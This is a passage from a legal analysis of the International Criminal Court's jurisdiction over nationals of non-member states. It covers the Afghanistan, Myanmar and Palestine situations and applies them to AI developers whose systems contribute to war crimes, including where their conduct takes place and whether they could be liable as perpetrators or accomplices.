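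The United States has not applied its objection to the Court trying nationals of non-member states evenly. Sadat (2023), in *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court*, describes this objection as the official American position for a long time, at least until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. President Biden called the Court's warrant for Putin justified in 2023, then called the warrant for Israel's prime minister "outrageous" in 2024. The Court's jurisdiction has the same territorial basis in both cases. This inconsistency would make it harder for the United States to claim that it had persistently objected to an emerging customary rule, though it does not show that the objection is wrong.

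### Whether the Statute binds the home state

The simplest version of the objection is based on article 34 of the Vienna Convention. On this view, if 125 governments cannot impose duties on the United States by treaty, they cannot subject its citizens to a court that way either.

Gennady Danilenko, in *The Statute of the International Criminal Court and Third States* (2000), replied that prosecuting a person imposes no obligation on that person's government. The United States does not have to arrest the suspect, hand over evidence or contribute to the Court's budget. An American who commits a murder in Nairobi can face trial in Kenya without Washington's permission. The *Lotus* case arose from a trial of this kind. Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas killed eight Turks, and the international court found that Turkey had broken no rule.

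American courts have also tried foreigners under laws that implement treaties their home states had not joined. In 1985 Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese national, led the hijacking in Beirut of a Jordanian airliner carrying American passengers. Two years later American agents arrested him in international waters and took him to Washington. Prosecutors charged him partly under a statute that implements the 1979 convention against hostage-taking, which Lebanon had not joined at the time. In *United States v. Yunis* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction.

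The United States cannot easily defend the *Yunis* prosecution while insisting that a treaty can never expose nationals of a non-member state to trial. But *Yunis* does not settle the whole dispute. American hostages gave the United States its own connection to the crime, and Congress had passed a statute that covered it. The trial also took place in a national court, so the case leaves open whether a state may pass such a prosecution to an international court.

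Verfassungsblog's *Why the International Criminal Court's Jurisdiction Doctrinally Attaches to Israeli and Russian* (2024) replies more broadly that treaty law exists within general international law, which has always allowed states to act together against grave attacks on the international order. It concludes that a government cannot use a rule about treaties to shield people who commit such crimes. The essay relies heavily on Grotius and Vattel, who wrote in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries about when rulers may punish other rulers by war. Their work is fairly weak support for a modern court's jurisdiction, and weaker still for trying a private company's employees, who threaten nobody's sovereignty. Danilenko's point is narrower and seems enough to answer this part of the objection.

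### Whether a state can lend its power to try foreigners

A more serious difficulty concerns *delegated jurisdiction*, the theory that member states lend the Court their own power to try anyone who commits crimes on their territory. Madeline Morris, in *High Crimes and Misconceptions* (2001), accepted that Kenya may try an American but denied that Kenya may therefore hand the American over to the Court. The customary rule on territorial jurisdiction developed around national courts, and in her view nobody has shown that states agreed to extend it to an international court.

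Morris also thought that the change of court matters in practice. If Kenya charges an American, the US government can negotiate with the Kenyan government, put pressure on it or offer a trial at home. It largely loses those options once an independent court has the case. An international court's judgment also carries more authority than a Kenyan court's and can shape the law for every other state. Ruth Wedgwood, in *The International Criminal Court: An American View* (1999), raised similar doubts about delegation and worried about how the Court would decide disputed questions in the law of war, such as which targets an air force may bomb.

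Dapo Akande, in *The Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court over Nationals of Non-parties* (2003), argued that states already transfer criminal cases to one another without asking the suspect's home state, and that they have previously set up international courts to try foreigners. The best known is the Nuremberg tribunal, which four Allied powers created by treaty. Its judges held that those powers had "done together what any one of them might have done singly". But the Allies were governing Germany at the time and could arguably consent on its behalf, so Nuremberg is a weaker precedent for trying people without their home state's consent.

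The Special Court for Sierra Leone is a better precedent for trying nationals of a state that has not consented. Sierra Leone and the United Nations created it by agreement in 2002, and Liberia was not a party. In 2012 the court convicted Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, of aiding and abetting rebels who committed atrocities in Sierra Leone. Taylor had supplied them from across the border. The Security Council had asked for the court, as a defender of the consent objection can point out, but it did not use its binding powers to create it. The court therefore seems to have rested on the consent of Sierra Leone and the UN, without Liberia's.

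Critics and defenders of the Court also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Sadat quotes a 2001 reply to the American position by the law professor Michael Scharf, who argued from *Lotus* that the question is "whether any international legal rule exists that would prohibit" such a court. On this approach, Morris would have to find a rule against delegation, and showing that older practice concerned national courts would not be enough. Her practical points are good reasons for a government to dislike the territorial rule, but they do not establish a rule against delegation.

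#### What a state has already given away

Delegation does create one real problem, because a member cannot lend the Court a power it does not have. *The court that forgot the law*, a JNS opinion piece, applies this to Palestine. The Oslo Accords of the 1990s gave the Palestinian Authority no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis, so on this view it had none to pass on. Afghanistan raises the same problem, because its agreements with the United States let only American courts prosecute American soldiers.

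One possible answer is that such agreements restrict when a state may use its jurisdiction but do not remove it. If a state promises the United States not to try American soldiers and then breaks that promise, the United States may complain. This answer works better for Afghanistan, an established state that agreed to limit its use of jurisdiction it already had, than for the Palestinian Authority, which Israel says never had that jurisdiction.

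Sadat avoids the problem by rejecting the idea that states delegate their own jurisdiction to the ICC. She argues that states "confer" jurisdiction on an international court because they want it to do things they cannot do themselves. The ICJ, for example, decides disputes between governments, which no national court could do. A limit on one member's domestic powers therefore does not automatically limit the ICC.

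Sadat's comparison with the ICJ is of limited help, because the ICJ decides only cases between states that have consented. It shows that states can create new judicial powers over themselves, but the United States objects to power over outsiders. Sadat argues that the members may confer that power because the crimes concern the international community as a whole. She accepts that her theory covers only crimes under international law.

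If a future AI treaty made it a crime to train a certain kind of model, the offence would not yet be a crime under general international law. The treaty's drafters would have to rely on delegated jurisdiction, which works for any offence that the state where it was committed could punish in its own courts.

The problem of a state having already given away its power to prosecute will often not arise for company staff, because agreements on hosting foreign troops usually protect soldiers more fully than contractors. Under the 2014 security agreement between the United States and Afghanistan, American courts had exclusive jurisdiction over American soldiers, but Afghanistan kept the right to try American contractors and their employees. The staff in Case 1 would want to check whether the territorial state had signed an agreement that gave contractors more protection.

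### Whether a trial of staff would judge their government

The objection also rests on a distinction Morris drew between crimes that a person commits privately and acts that carry out official policy. A court that tries someone for carrying out a policy may have to decide whether the policy was lawful, even though the government that adopted it has not agreed to let the court decide that.

The rule that stops the ICJ from judging an absent state takes its name from the *Monetary Gold* judgment of 1954. In 1943, German forces took gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank, and Italy later claimed it from the Allied governments that had recovered it. Italy's claim depended on showing that Albania had wronged it by seizing the bank. Albania was not part of the case, and the court declined to decide because Albania's legal interests would be "the very subject-matter" of its decision.

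The Afghanistan investigation shows why the United States might rely on this principle. In a 2017 request, the prosecutor alleged torture by American forces and the CIA "pursuant to a policy approved by the US authorities", according to Human Rights Watch. A trial on that allegation would come very close to judging the American government.

Even so, the *Monetary Gold* principle is a poor fit for criminal trials. It protects states from rulings on their legal responsibility, while the ICC decides only whether an individual is guilty. Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute provides that an individual's guilt has no effect on the responsibility of states. Akande argued that the principle does not prevent the Court from trying such officials. The ICJ itself has applied it narrowly. In 1992 it allowed Nauru to sue Australia over phosphate mining, although a ruling against Australia might imply that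 Britain and New Zealand, which had administered the island with Australia, were also at fault.

In Case 1 the Court would have to find that soldiers committed war crimes and that the company's staff helped them. Neither finding would require it to rule that the United States had broken international law, even if American officials had approved the sale. Case 2 is easier still, because the managers who overrode their own safety findings were pursuing their company's interests. The Court would have to judge a state's foreign policy only if a government had ordered the release.

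The argument from *Monetary Gold* is much stronger for aggression. Nobody can commit that crime unless a state has waged an illegal war, so a conviction always requires a finding against the state. When the member states defined the crime in 2010, they limited the Court's jurisdiction over non-members. Under article 15 *bis*(5), the Court cannot try a non-member's nationals for aggression, or anyone for aggression committed on a non-member's territory, unless the Security Council refers the situation. The Court therefore cannot charge Russia's leaders with aggression for invading Ukraine, although it can charge them with war crimes committed there. In 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a separate tribunal to try the crime of aggression against Ukraine.

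The exclusion is evidence against reading a similar limit into article 12, because the member states wrote one expressly when they wanted it. The exclusion will seldom matter for AI developers, because few executives are in a position to direct a state's political or military action. After the Second World War, American military tribunals acquitted the German industrialists charged with waging aggressive war but convicted several of them of other crimes.

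### Heads of state and company staff

Cases against foreign leaders are harder to explain by delegation. In 2002 the ICJ held that a serving foreign minister has complete immunity from criminal trial in another country's courts, as do presidents and prime ministers. Kenya could not try a serving American president even for a war crime committed on Kenyan soil. If the ICC had only Kenya's powers, it could not try the president either.

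In 2019, however, the ICC's Appeals Chamber held in a case about Sudan's former president, Omar al-Bashir, that customary law gives heads of state no immunity before an international court. That ruling fits Sadat's theory better than the delegation theory. In *The Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court over Nationals of Non-States Parties* (2020), Monique Cormier accepts that members can delegate territorial jurisdiction but treats the immunities of foreign officials as a separate limit. Just Security describes the Court's approach as giving "limited protection" to the sovereign rights and interests of non-members.

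Most of the dispute over immunity does not affect company staff. Personal immunity covers only a few of the highest state officials, not the chief executive of an AI company. Staff who work closely with their own government's army might claim a narrower immunity that protects official acts. They would first have to show that they acted for the state as well as for a customer, and lawyers disagree about whether this immunity covers international crimes. In any event, Article 27 of the Rome Statute rejects official capacity as a defence.

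The difference between leaders and staff also matters politically. Arab News reports that diplomats from member states are willing to discuss the Court's power over non-members' heads of state, but think members are unlikely to agree to blanket immunity for all nationals of non-member states.

### Afghanistan and Myanmar

The Court's judges have applied the territorial rule to Americans, although no American has stood trial there. Afghanistan joined the Court in 2003, and in November 2017 the prosecutor asked to investigate crimes there by the Taliban, Afghan forces and Americans. The judges refused in April 2019. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *ICC Refuses to Investigate Crimes in Afghanistan, U.S. Torture* (2019), they found that the case met the jurisdictional requirements but thought an investigation would not serve "the interests of justice", partly because of political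 changes in Afghanistan and other important states.

The Appeals Chamber reversed the refusal in March 2020. It authorised an investigation into crimes in Afghanistan since May 2003, and into linked crimes in other member states since July 2002. The wider scope included secret CIA prisons in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, which Open Asia lists among the alleged sites. The judges did not decide what effect Afghanistan's agreements with the United States had, but left that argument for a state to raise later if a case reached that stage.

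The ICC's Afghanistan investigation led to no case against an American. From 2021 the prosecutor gave American conduct a low priority and concentrated on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State. On 12 November 2026 a pre-trial chamber closed the original investigation but left open a separate one into Taliban crimes since August 2021. The ICC's *Decision closing the situation in the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan* (2026) records that in nine years the prosecutor sought arrest warrants only against Taliban leaders. According to The Straits Times' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations*, the judges thought the prosecutor had not shown that the office could effectively investigate anything else there.

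The closure may not last. The prosecutor moved to appeal the next day. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Pre-Trial Chamber II of the ICC Closes (or Attempts to Close?)* (2026), the international lawyers Priya Urs and Miles Jackson point out that the Court's regulations let judges close a situation only after the prosecutor has decided that no further work is likely, which does not appear to have happened. The same regulations allow the prosecutor to reopen a closed situation. The decision did not hold that the Court lacks jurisdiction over Americans, so it gives the United States a practical success on Afghanistan but no precedent for Case 1.

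Myanmar is not a member of the Court, and its nationals are the main suspects in the Myanmar situation. Its army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh, which is a member. In 2018 judges held that the Court could examine the deportation because part of it took place in Bangladesh, and in 2019 other judges authorised an investigation. Myanmar refused to take part and argued that the Court had no authority over a non-member.

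The 2018 judges relied partly on a 1949 opinion in which the ICJ held that the United Nations exists as a legal person even for states outside it. They thought the same was true of the ICC, which had more than 120 members. This seems right, but it doesn't establish jurisdiction, because a non-member may have to accept that the ICC exists and still deny that it can try the non-member's nationals. The argument for jurisdiction depends mostly on the connection to Bangladesh.

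### Israel's pending challenge

The Court will probably have to give its fullest answer to the consent objection in the Palestine case. In February 2021 a pre-trial chamber ruled that Palestine was a member state and that the Court's jurisdiction extended to Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem (TRT World's *ICC rejects Israel's plea to cancel arrest warrants for Netanyahu, Gallant*). The majority, two of the three judges, declined to decide whether Palestine is a state for any other purpose and left the effect of the Oslo Accords for later. The dissenting judge thought the majority's reasoning was circular because it treated Palestine as a state on the ground that it had joined the Court, which only a state can do.

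Israel filed its own challenge in September 2024. It argued that even if an entity without sovereignty could accept the Court's jurisdiction, the judges must examine what powers that entity "actually possesses under international law" (State of Israel, 2024). On 21 November 2024 the pre-trial chamber rejected the challenge as premature and issued the warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, the former defence minister.

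In April 2025 the Appeals Chamber ruled for Israel on procedure, holding that the pre-trial chamber had not properly addressed the legal basis of Israel's challenge, and sent the matter back (JURIST's *ICC appeals court orders pretrial chamber to reconsider Israel's jurisdictional challenge*). The warrants remained in force. In July 2025 the pre-trial chamber found no legal basis for withdrawing them while the challenge was pending, and it later refused Israel permission to appeal (TRT World's *ICC rejects Israel's appeal bid over arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant*).

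The pre-trial chamber does not appear to have ruled on the substance of the challenge by early December 2026. In December 2025 the Appeals Chamber rejected a separate Israeli argument, that the prosecutor should have sent Israel a new notice after the war in Gaza began. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who advises the ICC prosecutor, told Courthouse News that this ruling "strongly implies" Israel will lose on jurisdiction too. His prediction deserves some caution because of his advisory role and because the ruling did not decide whether Palestine could give the Court power over Israelis.

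An Israeli victory would not necessarily help an AI developer. If the judges held that the Oslo Accords left Palestine with no jurisdiction over Israelis to delegate to the Court, the ruling would hardly affect Case 1 in an ordinary member state such as Kenya, which has full criminal jurisdiction over foreigners on its soil. The American staff would benefit only if the judges accepted the general claim that the Court needs a non-member state's consent to try its nationals. Accepting that claim would also remove the legal basis for the warrant for Putin and most of the Myanmar investigation. Nothing in the Court's rulings so far suggests that its judges are close to doing so.

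## Deciding where an AI developer's conduct took place

An engineer in California can help kill people in Kenya without leaving California. Under article 12(2)(a) of the Rome Statute, the ICC's territorial jurisdiction depends on where "the conduct in question occurred". Part of the crime must take place in a member state, but the engineer does not have to go there. The Court has explained most fully what counts as part of a crime in two decisions about the Rohingya, who fled from Myanmar, a non-member, into Bangladesh, a member.

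### How a crime in Myanmar reached Bangladesh

The killings, rapes and burning of villages that allegedly drove the Rohingya out all took place in Myanmar, and only the victims crossed the border. In April 2018 the prosecutor asked whether the Court could still deal with their deportation. On 6 September two of the three judges decided that it could (ICC, 2018). The third dissented because he thought it was too early to rule on jurisdiction.

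The judges held that the Court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of a crime, takes place in a member state. Deportation means forcing people across an international border, whereas forcing them to another part of the same country is forcible transfer. Crossing the border is therefore an element of deportation, and that element was completed in Bangladesh, a member state.

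Three other judges reached the same conclusion in November 2019, when they authorised an investigation. In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute on the Authorisation* (2019), they interpreted "conduct" as the physical side of a crime, which lawyers call the *actus reus*. For some crimes this includes a consequence. A killing requires the victim to die, and deportation requires the victims to leave. The flight of the Rohingya was therefore part of the crime, although the victims, not the soldiers, made the journey. If the Rohingya had stayed despite the violence, the soldiers could have been guilty only of an attempt.

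The judges then concluded that only part of the conduct had to take place in a member state. They looked at how states define their own territorial jurisdiction, because members could not have transferred more jurisdiction to the Court than they had. Many states, with China among the judges' examples, claim jurisdiction over crimes that begin abroad and finish at home. Others claim it over crimes that begin at home and finish abroad, or over any crime with one element on their territory.

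This reasoning applies to each crime separately. Most of the killings began and ended in Myanmar, so the prosecutor cannot charge them as murder under the territorial rule and can use them only to show how soldiers forced people to flee. Neither decision came from the Appeals Chamber, and later judges can reconsider jurisdiction even after the court authorises an investigation. A developer's lawyers could therefore reopen the question, although they would be arguing against two panels that agreed.

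### From refugees to data

The prosecutor's office has applied these decisions to computers in its Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes, which covers AI. The office consulted on a draft in March 2025 and issued the final version on 3 December 2025. The policy guides the office's choices but does not bind the judges. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the Court has no publicly known case focused on such crimes, so nobody has tested the policy in court.

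The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) treats a crime as taking place both where the conduct begins and where it ends. The office cautioned that the draft might not reflect its final views. The draft gives the example of an attacker in one country who disables a hospital's computers in another during a war, intending patients to die. The Court would have jurisdiction if either country were a member. The office thought the same would be true of a missile fired across the border.

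Data often passes through countries that have nothing to do with a crime. In paragraph 45 of the final policy, quoted in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026), the office "would not regard the mere transit of data" through a member state as enough for jurisdiction. In the draft, the office wrote only that it did "not presently anticipate" relying on transit. However, according to CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse*, the final policy allows jurisdiction over widely distributed systems if the computer activity is an integral part of the crime.

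That leaves unclear the cases between data that merely passes through a country and computing that forms part of a crime. During the consultation, Human Rights Watch (2025) supported the approach to data in transit but asked for a clearer principle on data stored or processed on servers in a member state. This matters a good deal for AI companies, which rent computing power in many countries.

### Consequences and wider effects

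The Court has accepted jurisdiction based on a result that is part of the crime, as a death is part of murder. It has never relied solely on the effects that follow a crime, such as panic or a fall in the local stock market. Wilmshurst and colleagues read the 2019 decision to mean that the Court could act where a victim died in a member state, even if the act of killing took place elsewhere. If the attacker in Case 2 released a pathogen at an airport in a non-member state and travellers died after flying home to Kenya, their deaths would probably give the Court a territorial link. The Court would still have to find that the attack was one of its crimes.

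Some crimes require no result. A soldier who intentionally directs an attack against civilians commits a war crime as soon as he launches it, even if it hits nobody. In the draft policy, the office read the Court's decisions as suggesting that such a crime also takes place where the harm occurs, unless the connection is trivial. The office would consider how directly the attack caused the harm and how serious the harm was.

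This seems sensible, but the Myanmar decisions do not quite establish it, because they concerned deportation, a crime that does require a result. The point could matter in Case 1 if the army launched its drones from a non-member state. The prosecutor could reduce the risk by also charging the killings themselves, since death is part of that crime's definition.

Some states go further and claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct solely because it has effects on their territory. Competition authorities often use this *effects doctrine* against foreign cartels. In 2019 the judges listed it among the theories that states use, but they based their ruling on conduct completed in Bangladesh. Some scholars think the Court will need the doctrine for crimes committed by computer. The prosecutor's office took no position on the doctrine in the draft because it expected the ordinary territorial rule to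 cover most of the cases it was likely to see.

Wilmshurst and colleagues advise the Court to be conservative here, because member states are likely to resent a broad reading of a carefully negotiated treaty. That is good advice, since some members are already leaving. A conservative reading would make little difference in cases like the three here, where either people die in a member state or no existing crime has taken place. National regulators can often act on the basis of effects within their own territory, but they apply different laws.

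### Where a person who helps from abroad acts

Company staff are more likely to face charges of helping with a crime than of committing one themselves. If an army commits a war crime in Kenya with help from company staff in California, "the conduct in question" could mean the attack or the help. The Myanmar decisions did not have to decide which.

The prosecutor's office wrote in the draft policy that the Court's case law had not addressed this. In its view, the Court has jurisdiction at least when the main crime takes place in a member state, wherever the accomplice was. Marko Milanovic, the law professor who led the drafting, gives almost exactly the facts of Case 1 as an example of the uncertainty. In *ICC Office of the Prosecutor Releases Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes* (2025), he adds that the office deliberately withheld some of its views on jurisdiction until a real case required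 them.

The conviction of Charles Taylor is a closer precedent than the case of Callixte Mbarushimana. The Special Court for Sierra Leone could try only crimes committed in Sierra Leone, yet it convicted Taylor of aiding them from Liberia. Mbarushimana was accused of helping a militia in Congo while he was in Paris. His case does not settle the matter because Congo and France are both member states, so the alleged crimes and the alleged help both took place on member territory.

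The office's minimum position also fits the 2019 decision, in which the judges tied "conduct" to the physical element of a crime listed in the Statute. Complicity is a way of being responsible for someone else's crime, not a separate crime on that list, so it makes sense to look first at where the other person's crime took place. German law goes further and locates an accomplice's offence both there and where the accomplice acted. A defence lawyer could reply that article 12 should refer to what the accused person did, since the Court tries individuals. That argument is reasonable, but it would put a foreign arms supplier beyond the territorial rule even when all the victims died in a member state, so the judges would probably reject it.

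The outcome is harder to predict when the help comes from a member state and the main crime takes place outside one. Suppose American staff in London update a targeting system, and an army then uses it unlawfully in Ethiopia, which is not a member. The minimum position of the prosecutor's office does not cover the Americans. Their British colleagues would fall under the nationality rule, so the Court might have jurisdiction over only the British members of the team.

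### Four ways of supplying a model

#### Remote access

Many companies keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it requests over the internet. If a customer uses the model to commit a crime in Kenya, the crime takes place there whether the servers are in Virginia or Dublin. The prosecutor still has to connect the company's staff to the crime, but that is a question of complicity, which includes what they knew and intended.

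The location of a computer matters more when staff operate it themselves from abroad. The draft policy cites *Shehabi v Bahrain*, a 2024 case about spyware that Bahrain allegedly placed on two dissidents' laptops in Britain. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that remotely manipulating a computer in the United Kingdom is an act within the United Kingdom. By the same reasoning, a Californian engineer who takes control of a targeting system in Kenya acts in Kenya as well as in California. The judgment concerned a state's immunity from a civil claim, so the ICC could find it persuasive but would not have to follow it.

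#### Continuing updates

An engineer who sends an update directly to a machine in a member state is in much the same position. The argument is weaker if the army's own technicians download the update and decide when to install it. If the army keeps all its computers in a non-member state, the update never reaches member territory, and the prosecutor has to rely on where the attack took place.

Updates help with proof because each one normally has a date, a version number and a record of who approved it. Investigators can compare these with the time of a strike to find out which version the army was using and whose work was in it. An update sent after the last strike would not show that its sender helped with any of the strikes.

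#### An overseas data centre

Suppose an army uses a model running in Ireland, a member state, to attack civilians in a non-member state. The Irish computers produce the model's output, so they do more than transmit data. Whether this computing is part of the crime probably depends on how the army uses the output. If the model itself selects targets and steers the drones, part of directing the attack arguably takes place in Ireland. If it only suggests targets to an officer, who then decides whether to strike, the computing looks more like help given from Ireland for a crime committed elsewhere, and the law on that is unsettled.

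A company might not know which data centre handled a request, since cloud systems can move work between countries automatically. The office accepted in the draft that conduct that uses cloud computing may take place in several states at once. It did not explain how much of the computing a state would need to host for the conduct to count as taking place there. A few seconds of processing on a borrowed server would be a weak basis for a war crimes trial.

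#### Downloadable weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns during training. Once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the company. The company's staff may have finished their work on the model in California months before someone uses it in Kenya.

Publishing a model's weights does not remove the territorial link. If someone uses the downloaded model to commit an ICC crime in Kenya, the crime still takes place there, and in the view of the prosecutor's office, that gives the court territorial jurisdiction over anyone complicit in it. A download server in Kenya would add little to this link, because it only stores and passes on a file. The prosecutor would find it much harder to connect the developer's staff to the crime than to establish where it took place, because the staff have no customer relationship with the attacker,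 send no updates and keep no record of what the attacker asked the model to do.

### Applying the rules to the three cases

Much of the evidence about where conduct took place comes from server records that companies routinely overwrite. The final policy therefore stresses early requests to preserve data, according to CircleID, and treats deliberately destroying evidence as an offence against the administration of justice. Member states must help the Court, including by compelling companies on their territory to hand over records. Records from a data centre in Ireland could thus be used as evidence even if the computing done there was too minor to give the Court jurisdiction.

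Case 1 is also the kind the prosecutor is most likely to take. Wilmshurst and colleagues expect the prosecutor, at least in the medium term, to investigate computer activity mainly where it accompanies or assists physical crimes. The table assumes that the prosecutor can separately prove the crime and the staff's responsibility for it.

| Case | Fact that decides the location | Likely answer | Evidence that would prove it |
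|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: targeting system | The unlawful attacks killed or injured people in a member state | The Court has territorial jurisdiction over the attacks, and probably over staff who helped from the United States | Strike coordinates, weapon fragments and death records, with system logs and update histories that connect the software to each strike |
| Case 2: released model | The 400 victims died in a member state | The territorial link exists wherever the company released the model, but the killings may not be an ICC crime | Death certificates and forensic reports, with the attacker's devices or account logs to show which model he used and where |
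| Case 3: banned training run | Some of the training ran on computers in a state that has joined the AI treaty | The ICC has no jurisdiction, because training is not one of its crimes; a treaty member could have a territorial link if its law made the training an offence | Data-centre job logs, rental contracts and network records that show where each part of the training ran |

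## Fitting a developer's conduct to an existing crime

A death in a member state gives the ICC a territorial link, but the prosecutor still has to show that the death resulted from one of the crimes the Court can try and that a particular employee was responsible for that crime. Most harm from AI does not result from one of these crimes. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, or a model helps thieves empty bank accounts, the company may be prosecuted or sued, but nobody has committed an international crime.

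### What turns a harm into an international crime

The offender's aim of destroying an ethnic, religious or other protected group distinguishes genocide from other crimes. Wilmshurst and colleagues explain that the aim must be physical or biological destruction, so forced assimilation is not enough. The prosecutor does not have to show many deaths, but few developers will ever have the required aim.

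Publicly inciting genocide is a crime even if no genocide follows. The international tribunal for Rwanda convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, who helped run a radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi. An engineer who built a system to spread such calls could face the same charge, but only if the engineer shared the genocidal intent.

Crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which need not be military. The attack must involve many acts such as murder or persecution and follow the policy of a state or an organisation, and the offender must know about the attack. In 2010 ICC judges disagreed about what counts as an organisation when the court authorised an investigation in Kenya. Two of them thought any group capable of such an attack could qualify, while the third thought the group had to be similar to a state. A person acting alone is not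 an organisation on either view.

An act can be a war crime only if it is connected to an armed conflict. Wilmshurst and colleagues count 59 war crimes in article 8 of the Statute. The two that matter most for a targeting system are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A strike that kills civilians by mistake is neither of these, even if the mistake was careless.

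Many deaths from AI targeting will look like mistakes. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes such failures as chains of human and machine errors that are hard to separate. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, give the example of a system that marks a shelter for displaced families as a weapons store. Officers under time pressure tend to accept such recommendations uncritically, a habit known as automation bias. If the officer honestly believed that the building held weapons, there is probably no war crime for anyone at the company to be an accomplice to.

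### Why only individuals can stand trial

Article 25(1) gives the ICC jurisdiction over "natural persons" only. At the Rome conference France proposed letting the Court try companies too. According to *Of Code and Consequence*, the proposal failed because many countries' laws did not provide for corporate criminal liability and some delegates thought it incompatible with an international criminal court.

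Working for a company does not protect a developer, however. The prosecutor's 2025 policy on cyber-enabled crimes, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute*, commits the prosecutor to investigating crimes equally whether or not they arise from commercial activity.

Article 25(1) also creates a harder task for the prosecutor, who must find one person whose own actions and knowledge are both sufficient for liability. In a large company, the person who acted and the person who knew are often different people. A safety researcher may read reports of unlawful strikes but have no say over the contract, while the engineer who sends the updates never sees the reports. The Statute has no rule that lets judges combine one employee's knowledge with another's actions. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled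 Crimes in International Criminal Law*, calls this the "problem of many hands" and tests the existing law on four hypothetical scenarios, each with a different kind of human involvement.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 requires intent and knowledge by default. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted the second option as requiring near certainty. Recklessness, or seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, generally falls short of this standard, and negligence falls further short because it involves failing to see a risk that a careful person would have seen.

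One of Coco's scenarios shows how this rule could decide a case. A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. It destroys a school and kills dozens of children and teachers. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) could have convicted him. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, it held that recklessness was enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. At the ICC, the general would have a good defence unless prosecutors could show that he was practically certain the weapon would hit civilians.

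Error rates complicate practical certainty. Suppose an engineer knows that one in ten of a system's recommendations wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter, and that the army will act on a thousand recommendations. She can be practically certain that some strikes will wrongly target civilians, even though she cannot tell which. A prosecutor could argue that she therefore intends the resulting deaths. The defence would answer that the army still aims at fighters, and that civilian deaths from a known error rate are incidental harm, which is a crime only if it is clearly excessive. The ICC has not had to choose between these arguments.

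Thomas Weigend, an emeritus professor of criminal law in Cologne, considers a developer who hands over a system knowing that it is uncontrollable and will cause great harm. If a war crime followed, he thinks, a prosecutor could argue that the developer had caused civilian deaths intentionally (interview with Turkey's Anadolu news agency, *Yapay zeka destekli hedef belirlemede savaş suçu sorumluluğu insanlarda kalıyor*). A developer who only suspects that the system might cause harm is instead reckless, and most real safety findings are closer to suspicion than to knowledge.

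Coco reports a proposal by Christine Carpenter for strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent or any other fault, where an AI-enabled attack is "ultrahazardous". In a Chatham House paper, Wilmshurst and colleagues think that the gravity of an international crime counts against punishing people without fault. They seem right about the ICC, because its judgments carry a moral weight that strict liability could not support. The objection is much weaker for a fine or a civil claim.

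### Committing the crime through someone else

Article 25(3)(a) treats a person as a perpetrator if he commits a crime himself, jointly with another person or through another person. Committing a crime through another person means using that person as an instrument, for instance by deceiving him or by controlling an organisation whose members obey automatically. A company that sells software to an army does not control the soldiers in this way.

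Some scholars would say that a developer or commander can commit a crime "through" an AI system. Coco objects that the system is a tool, not a person, so whoever deliberately uses it to kill civilians commits the crime directly. The distinction rarely matters, because the user is a perpetrator either way.

Coco's first scenario is the clearest case of a technical specialist as perpetrator. A cyber specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's soldiers trust the system and strike these buildings. The specialist intended this, so he could be guilty of attacking civilians, provided that corrupting data counts as an "attack". A company engineer who sabotaged a product in the same way could be guilty on the same basis.

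Joint perpetration requires a common plan and a contribution without which the crime would fail. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a system's false alarms, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who orders the strike. If they had agreed on a plan that was virtually certain to lead to the crime, all three would be perpetrators, but an ordinary supply contract does not count as such a plan.

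Earlier tribunals used a broader doctrine called joint criminal enterprise. Its most extended form made participants in a criminal plan responsible for foreseeable crimes outside that plan. The Rome Statute does not mention the doctrine, and ICC judges have avoided it. Coco doubts it would help in any case, because some person must still have committed the additional crime.

A developer can also prompt other people to commit crimes. In Coco's third scenario, an engineer at an intelligence agency designs a social media algorithm to promote posts that incite violence against a minority, knowing that attacks will follow. Coco treats this as instigation under article 25(3)(b), if the posts influenced the attackers. He suggests judges could infer the engineer's state of mind from internal messages and design choices. A company that spread hatred only as a side effect of maximising engagement would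 be much harder to prosecute.

### Helping with the crime

Company staff are most likely to face charges as helpers. Article 25(3)(c) covers anyone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. In a 2016 judgment on witness bribery, ICC judges held that helpers must aim to facilitate the offence, and that knowing their conduct will assist it is not enough. But helpers do not have to share the perpetrator's aims. Coco notes that someone who assists a genocide only has to know of the perpetrators' genocidal intent.

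An engineer will usually say that her purpose was to do her job. This will often be true, and it is a serious obstacle for the prosecutor. But a person can have a commercial motive and a criminal purpose at once. If she removes a safeguard so that an army can bomb more family homes, she is trying to make those attacks possible, even if she does it for a bonus.

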